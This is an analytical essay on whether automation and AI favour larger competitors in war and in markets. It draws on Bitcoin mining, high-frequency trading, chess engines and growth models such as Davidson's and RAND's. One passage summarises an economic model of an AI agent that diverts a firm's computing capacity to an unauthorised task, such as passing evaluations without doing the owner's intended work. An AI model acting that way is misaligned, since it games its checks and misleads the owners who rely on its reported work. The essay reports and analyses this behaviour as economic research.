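*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that data and judgement depend on institutions, the shared rules, standards and procedures that keep records reliable and settle disagreements. An advertising company can learn from millions of similar cases and soon finds out whether its predictions were right, but wars are rare, enemies change their behaviour, and governments disagree about what they want. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the most routine parts of an army, such as logistics, personnel and administration.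 He thinks it will make armies "more reliant on people, not less".

His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan in the 1980s for an automated defence against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he believed nobody could make the software reliable. Military software usually became reliable only after people had used and repaired it in the field, and programmers sometimes flew to navy ships by helicopter to fix it. A missile attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

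The war in Ukraine supports Lindsay's view that new weapons need a large human organisation around them. It also weakens his argument about data, at least for narrow tasks. Ukraine claims to have made 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, according to Army Technology (2026), and a long war on this scale produces plenty of examples to learn from. Other countries can buy access to some of this data. Powers mentions an agreement with Britain to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop swarms of AI drones. The data may be much less useful in a war at sea or against an enemy with different equipment.

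### If AI also supplies judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is about AI that only predicts. In 2023 Lindsay described AGI as "still just science fiction". AI systems have since become much better at tasks beyond prediction, including designing experiments and repairing software. An AI programmer on every ship could perhaps make the repairs that Parnas thought there would be no time for.

Much of a commander's judgement is skill at working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, and nothing in Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument shows that AI cannot acquire that skill. Valuing outcomes is different, because a machine cannot discover a correct answer to how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner. But it could learn what a particular commander would say. An admiral could set the nine-to-one ratio once, and every ship in the fleet could apply it.

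Human judgement would remain essential in such a force, but a handful of people could provide all of it. An army with thousands of excellent officers would have little advantage over one with only a few. Even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that judgement becomes more valuable, human capital in the ordinary sense could stop being decisive.

The argument holds up better where leaders disagree. If a government is split between holding a city and saving the army, the AI has no single preference to learn. A smaller country with clear aims might use its machines better than a larger one whose leaders keep changing their minds. This organisational advantage would depend on a few people at the top.

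Armies would also still need data, because the enemy will try to hide. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers point out that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. They expect armies to use AI to manage decoys and false signals, which could confuse even an opponent with far more resources. They also note that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. That obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because a commander needs only a good enough answer to one case. A better reason to expect that a smaller force could still hide from a larger one is that decoys are cheap.

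The institutions Lindsay describes would still be necessary, but AI could do much of the work in them, and an army could copy a successful procedure to every unit. These institutions are likely to matter most while armies are switching to automated forces. The RAND researchers conclude that the advantage may go to the side that manages this transition best, because the transition requires armed services to accept losing many drones and to stop adding expensive features to them. A large, rich army with a long attachment to crewed aircraft could be slow to do either.

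### Who bears the losses

Soldiers' deaths are one of the main reasons a stronger side with little at stake gives up, and replacing soldiers with machines would prevent many of those deaths. A large country could then keep fighting a distant war for as long as it was willing to pay for more machines. This may be the most important way automation would favour large countries, and it doesn't depend on the machines being better than soldiers.

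Lindsay doubts that fighting with machines alone would settle many wars. War tests how much each side is willing to suffer, and a country that sends only machines reveals little about that. To find out, its enemy may attack civilians, spread the war to places without robots, or prolong it. He sees signs of this in the response to American drone campaigns. The weaker side's greater determination could therefore still matter even if machines replaced every soldier, but civilians would bear more of the suffering.

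## Markets where machines already compete

Machines already compete directly in Bitcoin mining, high-frequency trading and computer chess, although no fully automated armies have fought each other yet. People still design the machines, pay for them and decide how to use them, so none of these contests is fully automated. But the machines make the individual moves, so no side can lose because a worker was tired or frightened.

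### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public record of every transaction. Miners, the people and companies that maintain the record, add a new block of transactions about every ten minutes. Their machines compete for each block by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the miner with the first correct guess receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. Nobody can guess more cleverly than anyone else, so only the number of guesses counts:

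expected reward = total reward × (miner's computing power / network's computing power)

Bitcoin mining follows the contest function with m at 1 and equal quality on all sides. The network made just over 10^21 guesses a second in the week to 22 October, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). A miner with 1% of that power would expect to win 1.44 of the roughly 144 blocks mined each day, worth about 4.5 bitcoins. The owner of a single machine making 200 trillion guesses a second would expect to win one block every 95 years.

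Few people can wait that long, so most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Six pools mined more than 95% of blocks in 2025, according to b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*. Independent miners still win occasionally. According to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026*, they had found 41 blocks that year by 28 November, which is fewer than one block in a thousand.

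Pools do not own their members' machines, and members can leave, so the share held by pools exaggerates how concentrated mining is. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, traced payments from most of the largest pools to individual miners. The top 10% of miners controlled 90% of computing power, and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, controlled close to half. The true concentration may have been higher, because one miner can collect rewards through several accounts that look unrelated.

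Even so, those 50 miners had only about 1% of the network each. One reason nobody has taken over may be that, at equal costs, a larger miner gains less from each new machine. A new machine adds to the network's total computing power, which reduces what every existing machine earns. Each miner bears that loss in proportion to its share of the network, so a miner with half the network bears half the loss. A miner with a majority could also alter past records, which might destroy confidence in the currency and make its own machines worthless.

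Miners earn rewards in proportion to their computing power, so their profits depend on costs. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, by Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, surveyed 49 companies that together had nearly half of the network's computing power. In 2024, electricity made up over 80% of these companies' cash operating costs, and the median price they paid was $45 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

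A rough calculation shows how much this price matters. At late November 2026 prices, all miners together earn about $9.8 billion a year. Preliminary Cambridge figures in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) put their electricity use in December 2025 at a rate of about 190 million MWh a year. That gives an income of about $52 per MWh, and the table shows what is left after paying for electricity.

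| Electricity price per MWh | Average machine | Machine that makes twice as many guesses per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $22 | $74 |
| $45 | $7 | $59 |
| $60 | −$8 | $44 |

With average machines, a miner who pays $30 keeps three times as much as one who pays $45. Better machines make a larger difference, but only until other miners buy them too and the extra guesses reduce everyone's share. Most miners can buy them because they all depend on the same few suppliers. Neumueller and colleagues found that the largest chip maker had 82% of the market and the top three had over 99%.

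Chips may therefore give their manufacturers a more lasting advantage than they give miners. Makarov and Schoar describe Bitmain as the largest producer of mining hardware. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* estimates that a pool linked to Bitmain and smaller pools that pass on its work control over a third of the network's computing power.

Large companies can get cheaper electricity by signing bigger contracts or building their own power stations. Location also matters. Ethiopia has attracted miners since a large new dam increased its electricity supply. People still have to find such places and negotiate with the government, so human skill has moved from the competition itself to preparing for it.

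Makarov and Schoar also found that small miners tend to leave when the price of Bitcoin falls. In early 2018, after a sharp rise in the price, it took as many as 250 miners to make up half of the network. By the end of 2020 it took fewer than 50.

Miners now also have to decide whether to keep mining. Companies that provide sites and power for AI computing earn a median of about $180 per MWh, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026). That is over three times the income from mining in the rough calculation above. The same newsletter reports that miners have unplugged 23% of their capacity. But AI sites need better cooling, networks and reliability than mining sites, and only about 10% of the miners in the newer Cambridge survey had allocated any power to AI. Neumueller says converting a site takes "a lot of capital and a lot of expertise". Skill may therefore have a large effect on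 which miners convert successfully, even though it has little effect on their share of mining rewards.

### High-frequency trading

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. They earn part of their income from latency arbitrage, trading at prices that have just gone out of date. If S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago, for example, the price of a fund that tracks the same index should jump too, but for an instant some old offers to sell the fund are still open. Fast firms race to buy at the old price, while the traders who made the offers race to cancel them.

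A firm's size does not help it in the race itself, because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. A firm that is a few millionths of a second late gets nothing. In a 2015 model, Budish, Cramton and Shim showed that this rule creates a prize even when all firms have the same technology and see the news at the same moment, because one order still has to be processed first. They estimated that trading between S&P 500 futures and a single index fund was worth about $75 million a year.

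In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured how common such races are. They obtained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies, over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. Unlike standard market data, the messages included failed orders, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

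Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often won by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. On average, a share's races together took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. An average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in shares are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, or from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race.

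Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six won 82%. The same six accounted for 87% of the losses, counting only the first firm to fail in each race. The table shows the results for the three most successful firms.

| Firm | Races won | Races in which it was the first to fail | Wins as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 18% | 54% |
| B | 18% | 27% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 19% | 44% |

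The gap between these firms and the rest of the market was therefore much wider than the gaps among them. Firms outside the leading group rarely won, but even the most successful firm won only slightly more often than it came second. In about 4% of races, the order that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Once several firms have nearly the same technology, chance decides many of the races.

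Aquilina and colleagues do not compare the firms' sizes, so their results cannot show whether the fastest were also the richest. Speed is expensive because it requires microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges or even on their roofs. A microwave link costs the same whether a firm wins ten races a day or ten thousand, and at £2 a race only a firm that wins very often can cover that cost. Money is necessary to compete, but beyond a certain point more of it adds little. Firms also need, "perhaps most importantly, high-quality human capital". People are too slow to take part in these races, but the firms still depend on those who build the systems.

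### Computer chess

Quality is easier to separate from scale in computer chess, because organisers can give both sides the same hardware, as the Top Chess Engine Championship does for conventional programs. These programs still differ enough in strength to fill several divisions, and the same few usually finish at the top, so better software is enough to win this contest when resources are equal.

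Chess ratings also allow a rough comparison between better software and more hardware. If one program's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. If doubling a program's computing power adds 50 points, a program that is 100 points better on equal hardware would match a rival with four times the computing power. The contest function again takes the ratio form, with m at about 0.4, so hardware would matter much less than in Bitcoin mining. The actual gain from doubling varies with the program and the time allowed for each move.

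Greater resources can also produce better software. DeepMind trained its program AlphaZero by having it play against itself on thousands of specialised chips. In results published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading open-source program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but it published the method. Volunteers used it to build Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that won the championship in 2019 and 2020.

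Stockfish regained the title later in 2020, the same year its developers added a small neural network of a type invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. They reported that the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the old one. They later trained Stockfish's networks on data from Leela. A method that began in a rich company's laboratory was strengthening its free competitors within about two years.

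Open-source development makes it hard to keep a lead through secrecy, since anyone can study or copy the best program, but it has not made all programs equal. Stockfish's developers use large amounts of computing power lent by volunteers to play thousands of test games for each proposed change, and they keep only the changes that help. Part of Stockfish's quality thus comes from scale, which the project obtained through cooperation rather than by paying for it.

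The best chess programs now play so well that most games from the normal starting position would end in a draw, even when one program is clearly better. Organisers therefore give them unbalanced openings to produce more wins and losses.

### Why an economy or a war may differ

All three contests have rules that competitors cannot change during play and results that anyone can measure within minutes or hours. A developer can test a new chess program in thousands of games before using it, but a general cannot repeat a war to test a strategy. In Bitcoin mining, nobody has to decide what to look for or what a correct guess is worth.

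Rules can also determine whether scale, speed or software matters most. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short period and then run an auction, instead of processing them one by one. A lead of a few microseconds would then seldom matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, but the firms that profit from it have good reason to defend the present system. Competitors in an economy or a war can likewise spend resources on changing the rules.

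Bitcoin miners can also be stopped from outside. In April 2021, after a coal mine disaster in Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities shut down coal mines and cut off electricity to the area, which forced many Bitcoin miners there to stop for more than two days. Their computing power gave them no influence over the decision. An enemy could have the same effect by bombing a power station.

These cases give some support to the view that automation makes scale more important, but only Bitcoin mining comes close to a contest of scale alone, because its designers made every guess equally likely to succeed. In most other work, one design, argument or plan of attack can be much better than another.

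### What could separate equal competitors

One fully automated company might have better private data than another with the same money, energy and compute. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel points out that General Motors could hire any number of Tesla's engineers, or run AI workers with the same skills, and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving it was trained on.

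Whether a large firm can buy this advantage depends on where the data come from. A chess program can generate its own data by playing itself, so anyone with enough compute can get them. Exchanges sell their fastest data feeds to traders, which excludes firms that cannot pay but gives no leading firm an edge over the others. Collecting driving data requires cars on real roads. A rich company can put more cars on the road or buy a competitor that already has the data, but it may need years to catch up if nobody will sell. Patents can stop even a much richer rival, as long as courts enforce them.

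Scale can also help produce a better AI model, as it does for the AI developers. The chess programs suggest that a lead gained this way lasts longer when the method stays secret. DeepMind kept its program private but published how it worked, which was enough for others to catch up.

Owners may also want different things. Two Bitcoin miners with the same machines and electricity contract could choose differently about moving into AI. In the newer Cambridge survey, miners named cost as the main obstacle to this move, followed by the wish to stay focused on mining. Likewise, one owner might take out profits each year while another reinvests them all. A competitor cannot buy this difference, because owners' goals determine how they use their money. The difference resembles the unequal interests of two countries at war, and it could allow a smaller competitor to win a market that the larger one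 does not much want.

Even with the same goals, one company's AI might pursue them less faithfully. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent that divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without doing what the owner wanted. The agent cares about the firm's profit but also about its own score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity until the two are equally attractive at the margin:

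k × P = g / (d + b)

P is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and k is the share of income that people expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a disaster. The amount diverted is b. The constant g measures how much the agent values the unauthorised task, and d measures how quickly further diversion loses its appeal.

Suppose a firm has 100 units of capacity, g and d are both 10, P is 0.5 and k is 1. The agent diverts 10 units. If useful work becomes more profitable and P rises to 0.625, the agent diverts only 6. If P stays at 0.5 but the risk of a disaster lowers k to 0.8, it diverts 15, because the risk reduces the reward for useful work but leaves the agent's own score unchanged.

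Pinter shows that market prices can limit diversion by raising P. In the basic model, when AI agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees, wages fall, and the remaining useful work earns more. A fully automated company would have no wage bill, so it would lose this protection. Pinter's two-industry version partly replaces it, because a shortage of one industry's product raises its price and makes useful work there more rewarding.

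All firms in the model are identical, so it cannot show directly which would win. But if two companies had equal capacity, and one's AI diverted 6% of it while the other's diverted 15%, the first would have about 11% more capacity doing useful work. That could decide a contest between otherwise equal firms, but not one against a competitor twice the size. Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that all firms share, so a careful company would still be exposed to the risk its rivals create.

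Owners can make their AI agents somewhat more reliable by paying to check their work, and a company that runs many copies of one model may be able to spread part of that cost over all of them. Size could also create new problems, since Pinter finds that diversion can either rise or fall when one AI controls many firms. He also asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values for his model, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, since the AI models have no reliable way to measure diversion either.

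Two companies could also differ in how quickly they notice that their plans have stopped working. Patel, following Gwern Branwen, thinks internal planning needs profits and losses as an outside check. Without that check, an AI manager might keep pursuing a measure of success that no longer has much to do with what customers want.

Losses are an imperfect guide, however. Small Bitcoin miners often leave when the price falls, although they did nothing to cause the fall. A large company with reserves can survive its errors for longer, which gives it time to correct them but also lets it put off doing so. If a mistake costs $1 billion a year, a company with $2 billion in reserve has two years to find it, while one with $20 billion has twenty. This advantage shrinks if the larger company repeats the mistake in every copy of its AI, because its losses then grow with its size. A company with no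 competitors might not make a loss, since its customers would have nowhere else to go.

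## Whether the larger competitor grows faster

Large reserves help a competitor survive its mistakes, but they don't by themselves make it grow faster than smaller rivals. A larger competitor might win today's contest, keep the same lead for decades, or widen its lead until the smaller one hardly matters. The argument that automation concentrates power depends most on the last of these, which is also the hardest to establish.

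Ordinary growth leaves relative sizes unchanged. If two economies produce 200 and 100 and both grow by 3% a year, they produce about 3,840 and 1,920 after a century. The larger is still twice the size of the smaller, so each side has the same chances as before under the ratio form of the contest function.

The ratio changes only if one side grows faster. An economy that grows at 5% while its rival grows at 3% doubles its relative size in 36 years. But such differences often have nothing to do with size, and a small competitor that saves more may grow faster. The larger side has a systematic advantage only if there are increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

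### More copies and better ones

AI offers a specific reason to expect increasing returns. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI points out that a developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so its output more than doubles:

output = constant × I × T^c

I is the compute that runs the model and T is the compute that trained it. The exponent c measures how well training compute substitutes for running compute. If c is 1, ten times as much training compute lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the running compute. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

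Suppose one company has two units of each kind of compute and its rival has one of each. The larger company produces four times as much when c is 1, and 2.8 times as much when c is 0.5. Economies of human workers also have increasing returns, because more researchers find more ideas, but a trained worker cannot be copied.

Epoch AI then considers an economy in which AI also makes the chips. Every doubling of the chip stock eventually doubles training compute, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. Growth cannot accelerate forever, because developers can trade training compute for running compute only within a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training no longer improves a model at a given task. The calculation assumes that prices stay the same however much AI produces.

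Any company that can use a model benefits from its better training, even if another company owns more chips. If the smaller company can rent its rival's model or download one just as good, T is the same for both, and the larger company's advantage falls from fourfold to twofold. The formula also assumes that both companies use the same methods. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute, so a competitor with better methods can overcome a large difference in T.

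### Growth that rises with size

Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, a country that produces more cannot quickly turn the extra output into more workers. After full automation, it could build more computers and robots, which would produce more output and so pay for still more computers and robots. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic growth curve:

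Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. On this curve the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two economies that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with k set to 0.01.

| Period | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
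| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output at period 50, so some physical limit must take over before then. The smaller economy reaches an output of 2 at period 50, which is where the larger one began. It follows the same path 50 periods later, and this constant lag corresponds to a growing gap in output.

Davidson gives a more realistic example. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, or a 128-fold difference. The argument therefore requires very fast growth. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

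One reason for their doubt is that production has weak links, steps that hold back everything else. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after automation removes the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Automating a task therefore speeds up its improvement, but the remaining weak links limit overall growth.

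Weak links are a better argument that acceleration will be delayed than that it will never happen, because full automation would leave no task that only people could do. Land, energy and permits could still limit production. A delay would still affect the competition by giving smaller countries time to automate before growth becomes fast enough to leave them behind.

### Trade and mutual dependence

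The hyperbolic curve treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade benefit from each other's size, so the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading and all other countries formed a bloc, they would start with 75% and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

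He thinks a country that led in AI might reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the United States made a similar gain relative to the rest of the world, it would have about 70% of output. If China did so instead, it would have about two thirds. This is weak evidence, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92% of output elsewhere, and it is much easier to multiply a 1% share by eight than to raise the US share from 25% to 70%.

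Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others. For example, American companies cannot make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might accept that loss, stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get a favourable trade deal.

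How long an economy takes to recover from stopping trade depends on how fast it is already growing. An economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold loss in about 19 months, while one growing at 3% a year needs 37 years. The threat to stop trading is therefore credible only after growth has accelerated, and by then other countries may have automated too.

### Copying as a brake

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. DeepSeek trained its R1 model by copying and improving on American methods. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a better one, and a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

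The leader's own companies would spread much of the technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches workers in Germany to build advanced robots with their existing machines, and those robots then build the next generation there. A single American AI company might still collect most of the profit, but if several competed, the German factory owners might keep it. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, likewise expects commercial incentives to significantly affect how AI spreads.

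To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its companies want to make and that would enrich the country. Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it had more than half of world output, was willing to give up some output in the short term, and made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

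He also describes how a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Followers would otherwise catch up once technology reached its limits and the leader stopped improving. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system's energy and materials while it was still ahead. This would preserve its share, which would grow only if the first country to arrive could claim more than 90%.

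### Whether copying speeds up too

Copying may slow a leader down much less if discovery speeds up but copying does not. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares this to a cycling race. A rider 30 seconds behind on the flat is still 30 seconds behind on a descent, but the distance between the riders grows because both are moving faster.

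In its central scenario, poor countries automate ten years later than rich ones, and growth in a fully automated economy reaches 18% a year. Average income in developing countries ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. Something similar happened after the Industrial Revolution. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the new technology eventually reached Mali.

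*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) instead uses an equation in which a follower continually closes a fixed fraction of its distance from the best technology, so it copies more when it is further behind. The table compares the two assumptions for a leader that grows at a steady rate.

| Leader's growth per year | Leader's advantage if the follower is always ten years behind | Leader's advantage if the follower closes the distance at 10% a year |
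|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 18% | 5.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 1,024 times | 7.9 times |

The two assumptions give the same result at today's growth rates, so recent history cannot show which is right. Their results would differ enormously if output doubled every year. Under both, however, the gap widens only while growth is accelerating, then settles at a new level. It would keep widening only if growth kept accelerating or copying became harder.

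The historical evidence is mixed. Coefficient Giving cites a study by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, and the internet arrived only about six years later than in rich ones. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology after it arrives has widened. Lags between the United States and China would probably be much shorter than those between rich and poor countries.

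The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could gain an overwhelming advantage even if AI improved gradually. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 a year, it is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 a year, the same secrets put it only about five weeks ahead.

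A leader benefits far more from acceleration if it makes most of its own discoveries than if it depends on those of others. If every company keeps its discoveries secret, the leader has more ideas to build on and finds new ones faster, and its lead, measured in time, stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does, and that lead shrinks quickly.

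Copying can also shorten the time a leader could stop before a follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI development by a leader and a follower, distinguishes how far behind the follower is in calendar time from how long it would take to catch up if the leader halted. A follower six months behind may need less than six months, because it can copy some of what the leader had to discover.

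### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, models competition between two blocs, one of which starts ahead in AI. He asks when that early lead fades and when it becomes self-reinforcing. His model follows four gaps between the blocs: in the quality of their AI technology (x), in how widely they deploy it (z), in hardware (h) and in income per person (y). Leaving out the leader's initial head start, the main equations are:

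dx/dt = λx × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λz × z

dh/dt = μ × y + λh × h

The gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality and 4.6 means a hundredfold difference. β represents learning from use, ρ the extra deployment that better technology allows, and μ the hardware that a richer bloc can buy. A shortage of hardware slows deployment and limits how much the leader learns from it. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λx is negative, technology spreads and the gap closes, with a half-life of about five years at −0.14. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.

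A lead can grow even when technology spreads. If hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, the gaps widen whenever β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. With both λ terms at −0.2, λx × λz is 0.04, so the lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01) and grows if both are 0.3 (a product of 0.09). When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on chips and data centres, which allow more deployment and more learning.

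Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, 20% to 24% of the runs converged and 39% to 62% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

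Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 82 runs that reached it without such technology, all but two depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

### How much the assumptions decide

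These percentages are not the probabilities of real outcomes. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of the runs. Given the other ranges he chose, every run with a positive λx diverges. Most of the divergence therefore follows from his choice of ranges.

The results differed sharply with the sign of λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500, only 82, or about 5%, reached that gap, and more than half converged. The next table shows the overall result for other probabilities of a positive λx, with the rest of the model unchanged.

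| Probability that λx is positive | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma derived it from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast, and his own assumption that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap. The resulting figure measures how fast a leader might move away from its rival, but the model uses it as the rate at which the gap compounds, a much stronger assumption. With λx at 0.50 and no other feedback, a 10% technology lead becomes more than a million-fold in ten years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer runs would diverge, and unlimited divergence would become a very large but finite gap.

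There is no agreed estimate of whether λx would be positive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains how AI researchers could build better AI researchers, but lists two obstacles. New ideas usually become harder to find, and experiments need compute and data, which may not grow as fast as the number of AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the balance as a number, r*. If r* is 1.2, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate of technology by 0.2%, and progress accelerates. If r* is 0.8, the growth rate falls by 0.2%.

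Even an r* above 1 would not guarantee a positive λx, because r* describes one developer's progress and λx describes the gap that remains after rivals have copied what they can. The small gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones suggests that copying is currently strong, though it could weaken if leading developers stopped selling their best models.

Sytsma's model also tests whether being ahead in AI leads to faster growth, not whether being large does. It compares income per person and does not include population. If the follower had four times as many people, a hundredfold gap in income per person would be a 25-fold gap in total output. The leader could even be the smaller bloc. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China. In its simulation, China is the follower but gains once AI can produce independently, because it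 rapidly increases the number and ability of its AI agents. This result depends mainly on the assumption that China's rapid progress continues.

### Where organisation still matters

Organisational capacity could affect how quickly a country puts AI to use. In Coefficient Giving's scenario, once the leading economies grow by 18% a year, a country that automates one year sooner is about 18% richer. The Indian textile mills gained about as much in productivity from five months of consulting. Coefficient Giving lists several reasons why poor countries would automate later, including a shortage of managers who can reorganise firms, unreliable electricity and low wages. A robot that costs $50,000 a year would save money by replacing a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but not one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi.

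AI could eventually replace the missing managers, but someone would still have to approve power lines and factories. Earlier investment also matters. Conversable Economist's *ai and future growth* (2026) cites research by Bick and colleagues on why AI is boosting the United States more than other economies. They note that American investment in information and communications technology has been substantially higher.

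Sytsma treats the leader's better organisation as part of a head start that fades, and assumes that each bloc uses its resources efficiently. General Motors needed more than two decades to adopt Toyota's methods consistently, so differences in organisation can last much longer than the 24 months he allows. A lasting organisational advantage could help either side, including a smaller one that deployed AI faster.

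The follower's government also needs to act early. Sytsma tested a strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the income gap reached fivefold. The package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Starting earlier raised the 12% to about a quarter. A government that takes years to agree on a response would lose much of this benefit.

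Secrecy requires organisation too, because a leader has to stop its own companies and researchers from giving away what they know. Full automation would make this easier in one respect, since fewer people would know the secrets. But a company that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the income from selling them, and a less secretive rival may use income from its own sales to overtake it.

A single company might keep secrets better than a country full of competing firms, so Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. Suppose it has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If its monopoly lasts nine more months, it must double its machines and buildings every month to overtake everyone else in that time. At one doubling a year, which Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would need almost nine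 years. He considers it unlikely but plausible that a company would succeed, and later raised his estimate of the chance because AI might improve much further before the race to build machines began.

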